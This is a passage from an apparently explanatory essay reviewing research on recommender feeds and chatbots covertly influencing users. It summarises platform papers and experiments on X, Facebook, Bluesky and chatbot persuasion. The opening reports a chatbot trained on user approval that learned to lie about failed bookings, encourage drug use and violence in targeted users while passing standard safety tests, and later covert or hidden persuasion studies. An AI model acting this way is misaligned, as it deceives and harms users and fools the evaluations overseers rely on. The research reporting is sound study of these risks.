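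The chatbot learned to claim that a booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. In conversations that resembled therapy, it learned to encourage drug use and violence among users who rewarded encouragement. When only 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to identify them from details of their background and behaved well with nearly everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no worse than before training.

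Williams and colleagues had limited success in preventing this. Even when safety examples made up three quarters of the training data, they made little difference to the harmful behaviour, though they improved the chatbot's test scores. The researchers also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by casting doubt on the weather in New York.

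These conversations lasted one or two turns. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and the chatbot wasn't much more harmful. So approval over a single exchange was enough to produce targeted manipulation, at least with simulated users. Most of it involved flattering or deceiving users rather than slowly changing them. The chatbot came closest to changing users when they were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. It learned to leave out the drawbacks because simulated users who went ahead gave better ratings later. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic.

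### How far ahead real feeds look

The main objection to this argument is that many of the recommenders people use don't plan ahead. The ranking models at LinkedIn and X predict responses to individual posts, and don't search for a sequence of posts that would make someone more responsive months later.

Planning ahead is also hard. Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), who work at Pinterest, explain why in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*. Return visits are rare and delayed compared with clicks, and it is difficult to tell which of hundreds of earlier recommendations caused one. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of data, has to choose among an enormous number of items, and requires rewards that may suit one part of an app but not another.

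This objection was stronger a few years ago. Since 2025, several platforms have published methods for training on outcomes beyond the next click, and some of these use reinforcement learning. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a test on 40 million users of a video platform that compared reinforcement learning with a policy that optimized only one step ahead. Reinforcement learning increased the number of videos that people watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81%. But it optimized for results within a single session, which is far too short for most changes in users' tastes to improve those results.

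A system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, looks much further ahead, applying reinforcement learning to the long-term value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. According to *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), the company tested it on a fifth of the users of its short-video feed in late 2024. Average watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention, the share of users who come back, by 0.021%. Even a 0.02% gain is highly significant for a company of Kuaishou's size, according to the paper. The platforms and measures differ too much for a close comparison, but it seems much easier to keep people watching for a few more minutes than to make them return.

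Other companies keep short-term prediction but change how much each choice counts in training. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a new ranking model at Netflix. Separate models estimate how strongly each past viewing choice predicts good long-term outcomes, such as the member returning or exploring more of the catalogue, and choices with higher estimates count for more. Reinforcement learning improved the results further in preliminary experiments, but Li and colleagues postponed it because it was too expensive to train.

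Pinterest does something similar. Wang and colleagues looked for behaviour that came before occasional users turned into regular ones. People who saved images or followed a chain of related images were more likely to become regular users. Those who skimmed many topics were less likely to, after accounting for how much they had seen. The company now rewards its ranking models when a recommendation leads to promising behaviour later in the same session, and penalises images that people open and abandon almost at once. It uses such rewards in its main feed, related images, search and notifications. In one test, the number of weekly users rose by about 0.1%. An earlier Pinterest paper, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), reports on a model trained to predict whether people would come back to images they had saved. In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, clicks on saved images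 by returning users rose by roughly 1%.

Such a method could lead a feed to change Ines, even though it never plans a sequence, if the company's records include people like her. Suppose past users who clicked on provocative content clicked more in later months. Training would then give provocative clicks extra weight to account for those later clicks. If each counted for more than 1.25 varied ones, provocative content would score higher than varied content in the first session, because 0.40 × 1.25 is 0.50.

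This shortcut is unreliable, though. People who save many images may return more often because they already liked Pinterest, in which case encouraging others to save more wouldn't bring them back. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the links they found between deeper activity, longer sessions and faster return are observational. They relied on randomised tests to find out which rewards worked. Like LinkedIn's A/B tests, these tests couldn't show whether anyone's tastes had changed.

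### What company experiments select

A standard reply to the objection about short horizons is that even if a ranking model only predicts the next click, the company runs experiments on different versions and keeps the one that retains more users. This selection could favour versions that influence users, even without any planning by the model.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides the closest support for this reply, again from simulations. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when software changes the data it will later receive. A recommender can predict clicks more accurately by modelling its users better, but also by making them more predictable or driving the unpredictable ones away. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive to cause such a shift "hidden" if the learning method doesn't act on it.

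To find out what reveals a hidden incentive, the researchers built a simple game. In each round, a learning program could cooperate, losing half a point immediately but gaining a full point in the next round. They set the discount factor to zero so that training ignored the next round, and ordinary learners almost never cooperated, as intended. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to cooperate had collected their delayed points by the time the outer loop compared scores, so they were more likely to be kept and copied. In large populations, cooperation often became dominant.

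A similar pattern appeared in a simulated news feed, where showing users a topic always increased their interest in it. Adding the outer loop improved predictions but also made users' interests drift faster and further. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, the outer loop caused extra drift only if they were right more than 60% of the time. Rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, worked well in the simple game but not in the news feed.

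A company's experiments resemble this outer loop, but they select far more slowly, from versions engineers have thought of. They can still detect very small differences. Netflix gave its new model about 10% of its traffic for four weeks and found a statistically significant improvement of 0.006% in the company's main measure.

The length of the test matters more than its precision. Suppose a company tests a feed of varied content against a feed of provocative content, and all users resemble Ines and open the app once a day. After one week, the provocative feed averages 3.22 clicks per user and the varied feed 3.50. After four weeks, the provocative feed is ahead, with 18.2 clicks to 14. So the reply holds in this case, even if neither version of the feed plans ahead.

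If people changed ten times more slowly, with the click rate rising by 0.002 a session, provocative content would lose the four-week test by about 15% and wouldn't catch up until day 101. Pinterest tested its new rewards for three to four weeks, and even its two-month test of saved images would have been too short. Selection by experiment can therefore favour influence that produces a net gain in engagement within a month or two, but it tends to reject influence that lowers engagement at first and raises it much later. Very slow influence would have to avoid that early loss or arise as a side effect.

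Companies sometimes look beyond the first results. Pinterest's initial penalty for images that users quickly abandoned improved the overall figures for its main feed. After measuring for longer, the company found that less regular users were becoming less active, so it changed the rule for them. Here, selection for retention corrected a mistake in a short-term signal.

### When an owner or advertiser sets the direction

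A recommender's owner can also change users in a simpler way, by adding points to the score of something the owner wants people to like. The software doesn't have to learn that influencing users improves its results, because a person has already decided what to promote.

Companies routinely adjust their feeds for their own reasons. Netflix uses extra rewards to balance films, games, live events and podcasts, and to treat new releases differently from old ones. Pinterest rewards its main feed for getting people to engage with content unlike their established interests, and counts such examples double in training. Wang and colleagues justify this commercially, saying people are more likely to stay if they find new uses for the site. In a live test, the share of weekly users who put the site to at least two kinds of use rose by 0.18%. Many people would welcome this, but the same technique would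 also work for goals they would like less.

In a master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) simulated recommenders that were rewarded for making users' politics more or less polarized, and compared them with recommenders that had no such aim. Sparr sets out to show that deliberate manipulation is feasible, and does not claim that any platform does it.

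An owner's temporary push can also have a lasting effect on what a feed shows. Suppose the owner of Ines's feed adds 0.15 to the score of provocative content for six sessions and then stops. By the seventh session she clicks on it at a rate of 0.52, so a short-horizon ranking model now ranks it first without the boost. The six sessions of boosting lose the feed 0.30 clicks in total. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how this could happen in a field experiment where a platform temporarily boosted reminder videos late at night. If the next update included viewers' responses in the training data, those responses could affect what they saw afterwards. The paper predicts larger responses from viewers whose interests the system had more left to learn about. For these viewers, the feed may be discovering a taste they already had.

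Advertisers have the most obvious motive to change users, since they pay to make people want things. When they buy labelled ad space, users at least know that someone is trying to persuade them. A platform could hide the attempt by selling advertisers an undisclosed boost in the ranking instead.

Lost engagement limits this route. If Ines never comes to like the promoted content and keeps clicking at a rate of 0.40, the owner loses a fifth of her engagement for as long as the push lasts. An owner who only wants revenue would soon give up, but one who wants a political result may accept the loss.

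## What experiments on social media feeds have found

The simulated users changed because researchers had programmed them to, so their changes are not evidence for the argument's second premise, that feeds can change real people. Researchers have tested that premise with randomised experiments on real platforms. Most of the political effects they found were small, and some large studies found none.

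### Facebook's emotion experiment and the 2020 election

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some of the emotional posts from the feeds of nearly 690,000 users without telling them. Some saw fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words in their own, a drop of about one word in a thousand, and slightly more negative words. The paper caused an outcry because users hadn't agreed to take part. The effect was tiny, and people may have been matching the tone of their feed without feeling any worse.

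The next big tests came during the 2020 US election, when academics worked with Meta to change the feeds of Facebook and Instagram users for about three months. One experiment replaced the usual ranking with a chronological feed. Others removed reshared posts or showed people less from sources that shared their politics. Each experiment had more than 20,000 participants. People given the chronological feed saw a substantially different amount of political content and used the platforms less. But none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recount in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (2026).

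It is tempting to conclude that ranking has little effect on people's politics. Gauthier and colleagues' own experiment gives a reason to doubt this.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let its users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered those posts and added others. Gauthier and colleagues could therefore run an experiment without X's cooperation. Through the polling company YouGov, they recruited active users in the United States and paid each to use one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks that summer. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, about 85% of whom said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

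About three quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The study therefore contained two experiments. The researchers turned the algorithm on for some of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, and turned it off for some of the 3,759 who had been using the algorithmic one.

| Answer or behaviour | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
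|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top policy priorities that were Republican ones | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the algorithm on moved an index of all the questions about policy and current news by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Turning it off moved the index by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. A shortage of participants doesn't explain the difference, because turning the algorithm off was tested on three times as many people as turning it on.

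The algorithm changed what people thought about current events, but neither switch changed their affective polarization (how much they disliked the other party) or which party they said they supported.

Turning the algorithm on changed people's opinions, but turning it off didn't change them back. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that people follow new accounts while the algorithm is on and keep following them after it is off. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each version of their feed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained 20% more conservative posts, 3% more liberal posts and 27% more posts by political activists, but 58% fewer from news organisations. People who were new to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, and people who stopped using it didn't unfollow the ones they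 already followed.

Suppose Ines, the X user who clicked on a thread about bus lanes, follows three campaigners against bus lanes after the algorithm shows her their posts. If she then switches to the chronological feed, she stops seeing strangers' posts but still sees the campaigners', because that feed consists of posts from accounts she follows. Gauthier and colleagues found this pattern after seven weeks. The chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Only 599 people supplied feeds at the end of the study, so the exact figure is uncertain.

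People had used ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram for years before researchers turned the ranking off in the Meta experiment. If ranking had already influenced which accounts and pages they followed, the chronological feed would still have been full of those accounts. The experiment found that removing the ranking didn't change people's politics within three months, but it couldn't test whether years of ranking had already changed their politics.

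Studies in which people were paid to leave a platform fit this explanation fairly well, since leaving removes the followed accounts along with the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite one that found less political polarization among people who left Facebook in 2018. Another, from the 2020 election, found fewer reported votes for Trump relative to his opponent, but the result did not meet the significance threshold set in advance. Quitting a platform also changes how people spend their time, so these studies can't isolate the effect of followed accounts.

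Nobody has run the reverse of the Meta experiment, which would turn the ranking on for people who have never had it. The X result gives a reason why Meta's algorithm could have had an effect that the experiment missed, but no evidence that it did.

The X study's evidence for this explanation also has weaknesses. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more frequent users than those who hadn't. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics and got similar results, but people who deliberately avoid an algorithm may also react differently to one. The shift seems to have occurred mostly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to be sure. The researchers didn't follow the people they had switched to the algorithmic feed after the seven weeks ended. They infer that the effect lasts from a different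 group, long-term users of the algorithmic feed, whose opinions didn't change when the algorithm was turned off.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching a whole algorithm on or off changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only one kind of content in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, which *Science* published in November 2025. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's X feed and sent it to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The extension could move any post that had at least four of these features.

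The study had 1,256 participants and took place during the 2024 presidential campaign. It lasted ten days, but the extension changed no feeds for the first three, so any changes lasted only a week. In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for half of the 727 participants. In the other, with 529 participants, it added hostile posts taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group.

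The published version reports that the changes shifted feelings towards the other party by two points on a 100-point "feeling thermometer", with no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans. An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.11 points warmer (confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06) and those who saw more became 2.48 points colder (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals are wide and only just exclude zero, so the true effects could be much smaller than these estimates or nearly twice as large.

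Removing hostile posts from the feed cut people's exposure to them by 91%, while adding them increased exposure by only 23%. If feelings changed in proportion to exposure, removing the posts should have had about four times the effect of adding them. The estimates don't suggest this, but the intervals around them are too wide to rule it out.

Emotions seem to have changed only briefly. In short surveys within the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more rated it about 5 points higher. In the survey after the experiment, neither group's emotions differed significantly from those of its control group. The change in feelings towards the other party did appear in that survey, but participants took it the day after the experiment ended, so it gives little evidence of how long the change lasts.

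Piccardi and colleagues also asked people whether the extension had affected their experience on X. In the 2024 version of the paper, 74.2% said they hadn't noticed any effect, and others guessed at changes that the researchers hadn't made. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that users "can't notice anything" about the reranking.

The 74.2% figure is good evidence that people often miss a change in what they are shown, but it doesn't measure how many failed to notice a change in themselves. It covers all the groups, including the controls, whose feeds the extension didn't rerank and who therefore had nothing to notice. The question was also about people's experience of the site. A person could have noticed more angry posts and put them down to the election, or noticed nothing about the feed and still realised that they had come to dislike the other party more.

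### Six months of altered feeds

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used the same method on a larger scale in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Their extension altered the feeds of Facebook, X and Reddit together from September 2024 to February 2025. They analysed data from 9,386 people, of whom 2,729 kept the platforms' normal ranking and the rest received one of five alternatives. Two alternatives moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up, and one of them also moved insults and outrage down. Another added posts from reliable news sources with a range of political views. The remaining two replaced some political posts, one with posts that both Republicans and Democrats were likely to value and the other with posts that went against political stereotypes.

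Across all five, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 points on the thermometer. Part of this came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party. Piccardi and colleagues' two points don't include that kind of change, because they measured only feelings about the other party.

Both papers compare their results with the long-term rise of affective polarization in the United States. Stray and colleagues equate 1.5 points with about two and a half years of that rise, which sounds impressive mainly because the rise has been slow, at about 0.6 points a year.

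The evidence that there was any effect is also not very strong. The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance, and polarization was one of three that changed significantly. If none of the feeds had done anything, and the ten outcomes were independent, there would still have been a 40% chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold. The estimates for all five feeds pointed towards less polarization, and two were significant separately, which suggests a real effect. But all five feeds were compared with the same control group, so if its members happened to be unusually polarized, all five would appear to reduce polarization.

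People who received the altered feeds were no less supportive of political violence and had no more empathy for the other side. They also didn't know more about the news, even when the extension added news to their feeds. They reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mostly because of the feed with added news and the one that challenged stereotypes.

The polarization result reflects less than five months of altered feeds, rather than six, because the last survey took place in the week before the January inauguration. Three of the five alternatives also started late. Only 3,739 people answered that survey, though those who dropped out didn't differ significantly from those who stayed. The extension worked only on computers, so participants who also used these platforms on their phones kept seeing the normal ranking there. That probably made the measured effect smaller than it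 would be if a platform changed its ranking for everyone.

The study measured time spent on each platform, which bears on whether a feed has an incentive to make people hostile. Participants with altered feeds spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. The 2024 version of Piccardi and colleagues' paper found no significant effect on time spent or likes. However, The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the published paper, reports that people with less hostile feeds spent somewhat less time on X and gave fewer likes. These experiments suggest that if a platform gains engagement from political hostility, the gain is small.

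### What people think everyone else believes

A feed can also change what a person believes about other people. If Ines sees angry posts all day, she may conclude that her neighbours are angry, even if her own views haven't changed. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, using Bluesky, a platform that lets outsiders build their own feeds.

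One experiment randomly assigned 2,000 Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, much as large platforms do. The second was chronological. The third, called "diversified extremity", moved constructive posts up and moved down posts that were likely to be toxic or came from people who post constantly. Participants answered a survey every week. Of the 1,834 who opened their assigned feed, 1,475 completed the study.

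According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, moral outrage and political content increased the most. The engagement feed showed roughly 37% more of this content than the chronological feed before the election and nearly 80% more afterwards. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* (2026) gives a lower post-election figure of 57.3% for political posts alone. The diversified feed contained less toxic and political content than the engagement feed in both periods.

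The effects on people's perceptions were smaller, and some went in a direction the researchers hadn't expected. People with the engagement feed came to think that their own political group disliked the other side more, particularly after the election. But before the election, they estimated the share of political posts on Bluesky about 3 percentage points lower than people with the chronological feed did, even though they saw more of these posts. This made their estimates slightly more accurate, since both groups guessed far too high. The paper's supplement puts the average overestimate at about 37 points for the chronological feed.

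The researchers also asked how acceptable other users would find toxic political posts. People with the engagement feed gave answers about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale, both before and after the election. They underestimated how tolerant others were of toxicity. (Northwestern's press release quotes Brady describing the reverse, but the supplement and Kellogg Insight agree on this direction.) Brady suggests that toxic posts often start fights, and people who see the fights conclude that others disapprove.

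Participants' own political attitudes hardly differed between the feeds. Brady and colleagues asked for views on six issues, including abortion, immigration and gun control, and measured how extreme the answers were. Before the election, people with the engagement feed were 0.46 points more extreme on a 100-point scale than people with the chronological feed, with an interval from −0.84 to 1.77. Afterwards the difference was 0.37 points. The intervals are narrow enough to rule out an average increase of more than about 2 points over eight weeks. But this measure would not detect people moving from mildly against a policy to mildly in favour of it, because their answers would be just as extreme as before.

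The engagement feed also didn't lead people to log in more often, but the researchers had told everyone to log in twice a day, which left little room for a difference.

### Slanted recommendations on an imitation of YouTube

Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that looked like YouTube and offered real YouTube videos. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they recommended a politically balanced mix of videos to some participants and a mix that favoured one side to others, then asked participants about policies related to the videos. Even heavily slanted recommendations had only limited effects on people's opinions.

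These experiments are good evidence against the popular story in which a few hours of recommendations pull an ordinary viewer into extremism. They are a weak test of slow influence, because participants watched for a short session and couldn't build up subscriptions that would affect what they saw the next week. Stray and colleagues add that results from imitation platforms may not carry over to the real ones.

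### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Platform and change | People | Time with the changed feed | Political result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta studies | Facebook and Instagram: chronological order, no reshares or fewer like-minded sources | More than 20,000 in each | About 3 months | No detectable change in attitudes or polarization |
| Gauthier and colleagues, on | X: algorithm instead of chronological order | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Opinions 0.12 SD more conservative, polarization unchanged |
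| Gauthier and colleagues, off | X: chronological order instead of algorithm | 3,759 | 7 weeks | No detectable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X: hostile posts moved down or added | 1,256 | 1 week | 2 points warmer or colder towards the other party |
| Brady and colleagues | Bluesky: engagement or diversified ranking compared with chronological order | 2,000 | 8 weeks | Some perceptions of others changed, extremity of own attitudes didn't |
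| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X and Reddit: five alternative rankings | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Polarization 0.03 SD lower |
| Liu and colleagues | Imitation of YouTube: slanted recommendations | Nearly 9,000 | A short session | Limited effects on opinions |

Some of these results conflict less than they seem, because the researchers measured different things. People's feelings about the two parties are usually stable, and Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is why seven weeks of X's algorithm didn't change them. People have had less time to form firm opinions about a recent event, such as a criminal investigation. If Gauthier and colleagues had asked only about polarization, as some earlier researchers mainly did, their study would have looked like another null result.

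But Piccardi and colleagues did change feelings about the other party in a single week, probably because their intervention was much more concentrated. Hostile posts made up about a tenth of their participants' feeds, and the extension removed nearly all of them. Turning on X's algorithm changed the mix of posts in many ways at once, and conservative posts rose by only about 3 percentage points. The reranking result is compatible with the Meta study of chronological feeds, although an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain sees it as a direct challenge to that study. A chronological feed removes some hostile posts and lets others in, so it may leave feelings unchanged even if hostile posts affect them.

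The direction of the switch explains why Gauthier and colleagues found an effect in only one half of their study. It may also explain why the Meta experiment on chronological feeds detected no effect. But it can't explain why Piccardi and colleagues found changes of similar size in both directions among people already using the algorithmic feed.

The platforms also differ. X is unusually political, and its algorithm favoured conservative posts in 2023, so any effect on users' opinions was likely to be in that direction. If a platform promoted both sides equally, users might move in opposite directions, which the average wouldn't show. Bluesky's users lean left, and many presumably had firm views on abortion or gun control well before the study began.

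The length of the experiments explains little of the difference in their results. The shortest experiment on a real feed since 2020 produced one of the clearest effects, while three months of changes on Facebook produced none. No experiment has kept people on randomly assigned feeds for several years, so it is unknown whether effects grow over that time. Some of the disagreement may also be noise, since even the Meta studies could have missed an effect as small as the one Stray and colleagues found.

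### Influence without proof of manipulation

These experiments are strong evidence that feeds can influence people, but they provide much less evidence about manipulation. Under the definitions that Susser and colleagues, Noggle and Klenk propose, manipulation depends on what the person influencing others wanted, believed or cared about when choosing a method, and surveys of users can't show that.

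The conservative shift on X could have come from an owner who wanted it, which would be a clear case of hidden influence if users didn't know. It could equally have come from a ranking algorithm designed to increase engagement that happened to favour posts by conservative activists. Engagement clearly mattered, since posts in the algorithmic feed had on average almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the platform. Their own experiment ended about ten months before Musk publicly endorsed Trump. This evidence doesn't rule out a deliberate tilt in 2023, but the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

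The best-documented cases of intentional influence through feeds are the experiments themselves. Piccardi and colleagues tried to change how people felt about the opposing political party without telling them in which direction. Their participants had agreed to take part and knew that the extension would alter their feeds, whereas Facebook gave the users in its 2012 experiment no such warning.

The researchers also mostly measured political opinions, feelings about parties and beliefs about other users, which is too narrow a range to support the argument about slow influence. They didn't test whether a feed can give someone a new taste, as the music service did for the imaginary listener Omar. The accounts that people chose to follow on X are the closest measure of a preference shift, because following someone is a choice about what to see in future. But a person may follow a conservative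 activist either because the algorithm created a new interest or because it introduced them to someone they would always have liked.

None of the experiments applied Carroll and colleagues' test of whether a system adjusts to keep its influence. The researchers changed the feed and observed the users. To apply the test to X, they would need to make a group of users harder to influence and then record whether the ranking changed for them.

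## What experiments on covert persuasion by chatbots have found

A feed selects from posts that other people have written, whereas a chatbot writes its own text for each reader. The chatbot's owner can therefore influence the wording of its answers as well as what they include.

### Steering without arguing

Suppose Ines asks a chatbot for a quiet hotel in Lisbon. It names four hotels and leaves out a cheaper fifth. It describes the first in detail, mentioning a nearby museum because it remembers she likes museums, and gives the others one line each, with a warning about street noise. Every sentence may be true and none looks like an argument, but Ines is now more likely to book the first hotel. If she asks for help with an email to the council about bus lanes, the chatbot can also suggest endings for her own sentences.

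A chatbot's answers can be slanted without anyone planning it. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit by CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, in the last days before the US midterms. In the audit, 160 people asked ChatGPT the same election questions in their own accounts, with its memory on and off. Two language models rated the answers, which leaned 0.10 standard deviations (SD) further towards the user's own party with memory on than with it off. The lean came from what the answers emphasised, and the auditors found no substantial difference in sources or tone. ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) reports a repeat audit a week after the election, which found a lean of 0.08 SD that could be due to chance. The audits didn't measure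 the effect on readers, but a lean towards what people already think seems more likely to harden their views than to change them.

Advertising can also slant a model's answers, even if nobody tells it to favour the product. Portfolio's *Észrevétlenül terelhetik a reklámok az AI gyógyszerajánlásait* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers an experiment in which researchers from Harvard and Mount Sinai asked 12 language models to choose prescription drugs for imaginary patients. When the researchers put a labelled advertisement at the start of the question, the models chose the advertised drug 47.6% of the time, up from 35.0%. The effect ranged from 35 percentage points for one of Google's models to nothing detectable for some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. No patients or doctors took part, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have followed the advice.

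A slant that nobody intended may have little effect on readers. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), people talked about politics with models that either argued for a side on instruction or only provided information. The models' arguments changed people's opinions. When the models only provided information, their natural lean had no detectable effect, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out any effect the researchers had decided in advance was large enough to matter. These results don't show what a deliberate, hidden slant could do over weeks of ordinary use.

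### Eight weeks of hidden political argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

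Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that chatbots pose to democracy, because these experiments assign people to openly persuasive conversations, and a chatbot can't force its users into those.

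This is the strongest evidence so far against the idea that a chatbot could quietly change its users' politics within a couple of months, but the estimate is less precise than it looks. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, reliably detecting an effect of 0.034 SD would take about 14,000 people per group, and this study had roughly 1,050 if the groups were equal. A simple comparison between two groups of that size has a margin of error of about 0.085 SD either way, although adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow it. The true effect could easily be zero, but it could also be around 0.1 SD, close to the shift Gauthier and colleagues found after seven weeks of X's algorithm.

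The result also depends on how often people brought up the policy. Most people use chatbots for work, recipes and homework, and many may go eight weeks without mentioning a particular economic policy. If only a tenth of the group had discussed it, and covert argument had moved them as far as the open conversation moved the third group, the average shift would have been 0.036 SD, almost exactly what the researchers found. If everyone had discussed it often, the same average would mean covert argument barely works. An owner who waited for the topic to arise would achieve little in either case, but in the first case they could have more influence by choosing subjects people raise every day, such as food, money or relationships.

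Even for a chatbot with a billion users, the 1-point shift in the experiment could mean a smaller change in total public support. The experiment's chatbot pushed each person away from their own view, so supporters and opponents of the policy moved in opposite directions. An owner who wanted to promote the policy would push only one way. If half the public opposed it and covert argument won over 1% of those opponents, total support would rise by half a percentage point.

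If many participants noticed the slant, that might help explain why it had so little effect. But even if few noticed, an effect this small doesn't fit the idea that a chatbot substantially changes people without their knowledge.

### How quickly persuasion fades

The contrast between 1 point and 21 probably exaggerates the difference in lasting influence, because the open conversation came at the end and its effect may have had little time to fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up of persuasion by chatbots. Participants discussed British policy issues by text with either a language model or a human persuader, such as a champion debater or a professional canvasser, and weren't told which. The researchers instructed the model to persuade by providing information, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

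In September 2026, a median of ten months later, 2,782 participants from the three studies of political attitudes answered the same questions again. Among them, the effect of talking to a model had fallen from 12.9 percentage points just after the conversation to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of talking to a human had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. In a separate study that asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to charity, the model initially raised donations by 21 percentage points of the bonus, but about four and a half months later neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

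The researchers hadn't registered this follow-up in advance. The interval around 1.9 is also wide, so anywhere from about 3% to 26% of the original effect could have survived. Still, some of it probably lasted. If the 21-point shift in the experiment by Velez and colleagues faded by the same proportion, about 3 points would remain after ten months.

Most of the fading seems to happen early. In an earlier study by Hackenburg and others, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), David Rand, a researcher at Cornell, said that in related experiments about half the effect remained after a month in Britain and about a third in the United States. If the effect kept fading at these rates, practically nothing would be left after ten months. The part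 that survives the first month may therefore fade more slowly, although the studies being compared used different models and participants.

All these figures come from one or two conversations. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, had 770 Italian adults talk to a chatbot about the same topic once a week for four weeks. People's convictions stayed largely stable, though some participants, particularly those who trusted language models more, reported changing their opinions more. The study is a weak test of covert influence, because the software offered participants ready-made replies that challenged the chatbot's claims. The study also had no comparison group that didn't talk to a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or compound the effect, and the argument's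 third premise depends on the answer.

### A chatbot that sells books

Shopping experiments have produced much larger effects. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book to receive after the study. Participants searched a catalogue of about 5,500 real titles using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading language models. Each time the system retrieved a set of books, it randomly marked a fifth of them as sponsored.

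| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

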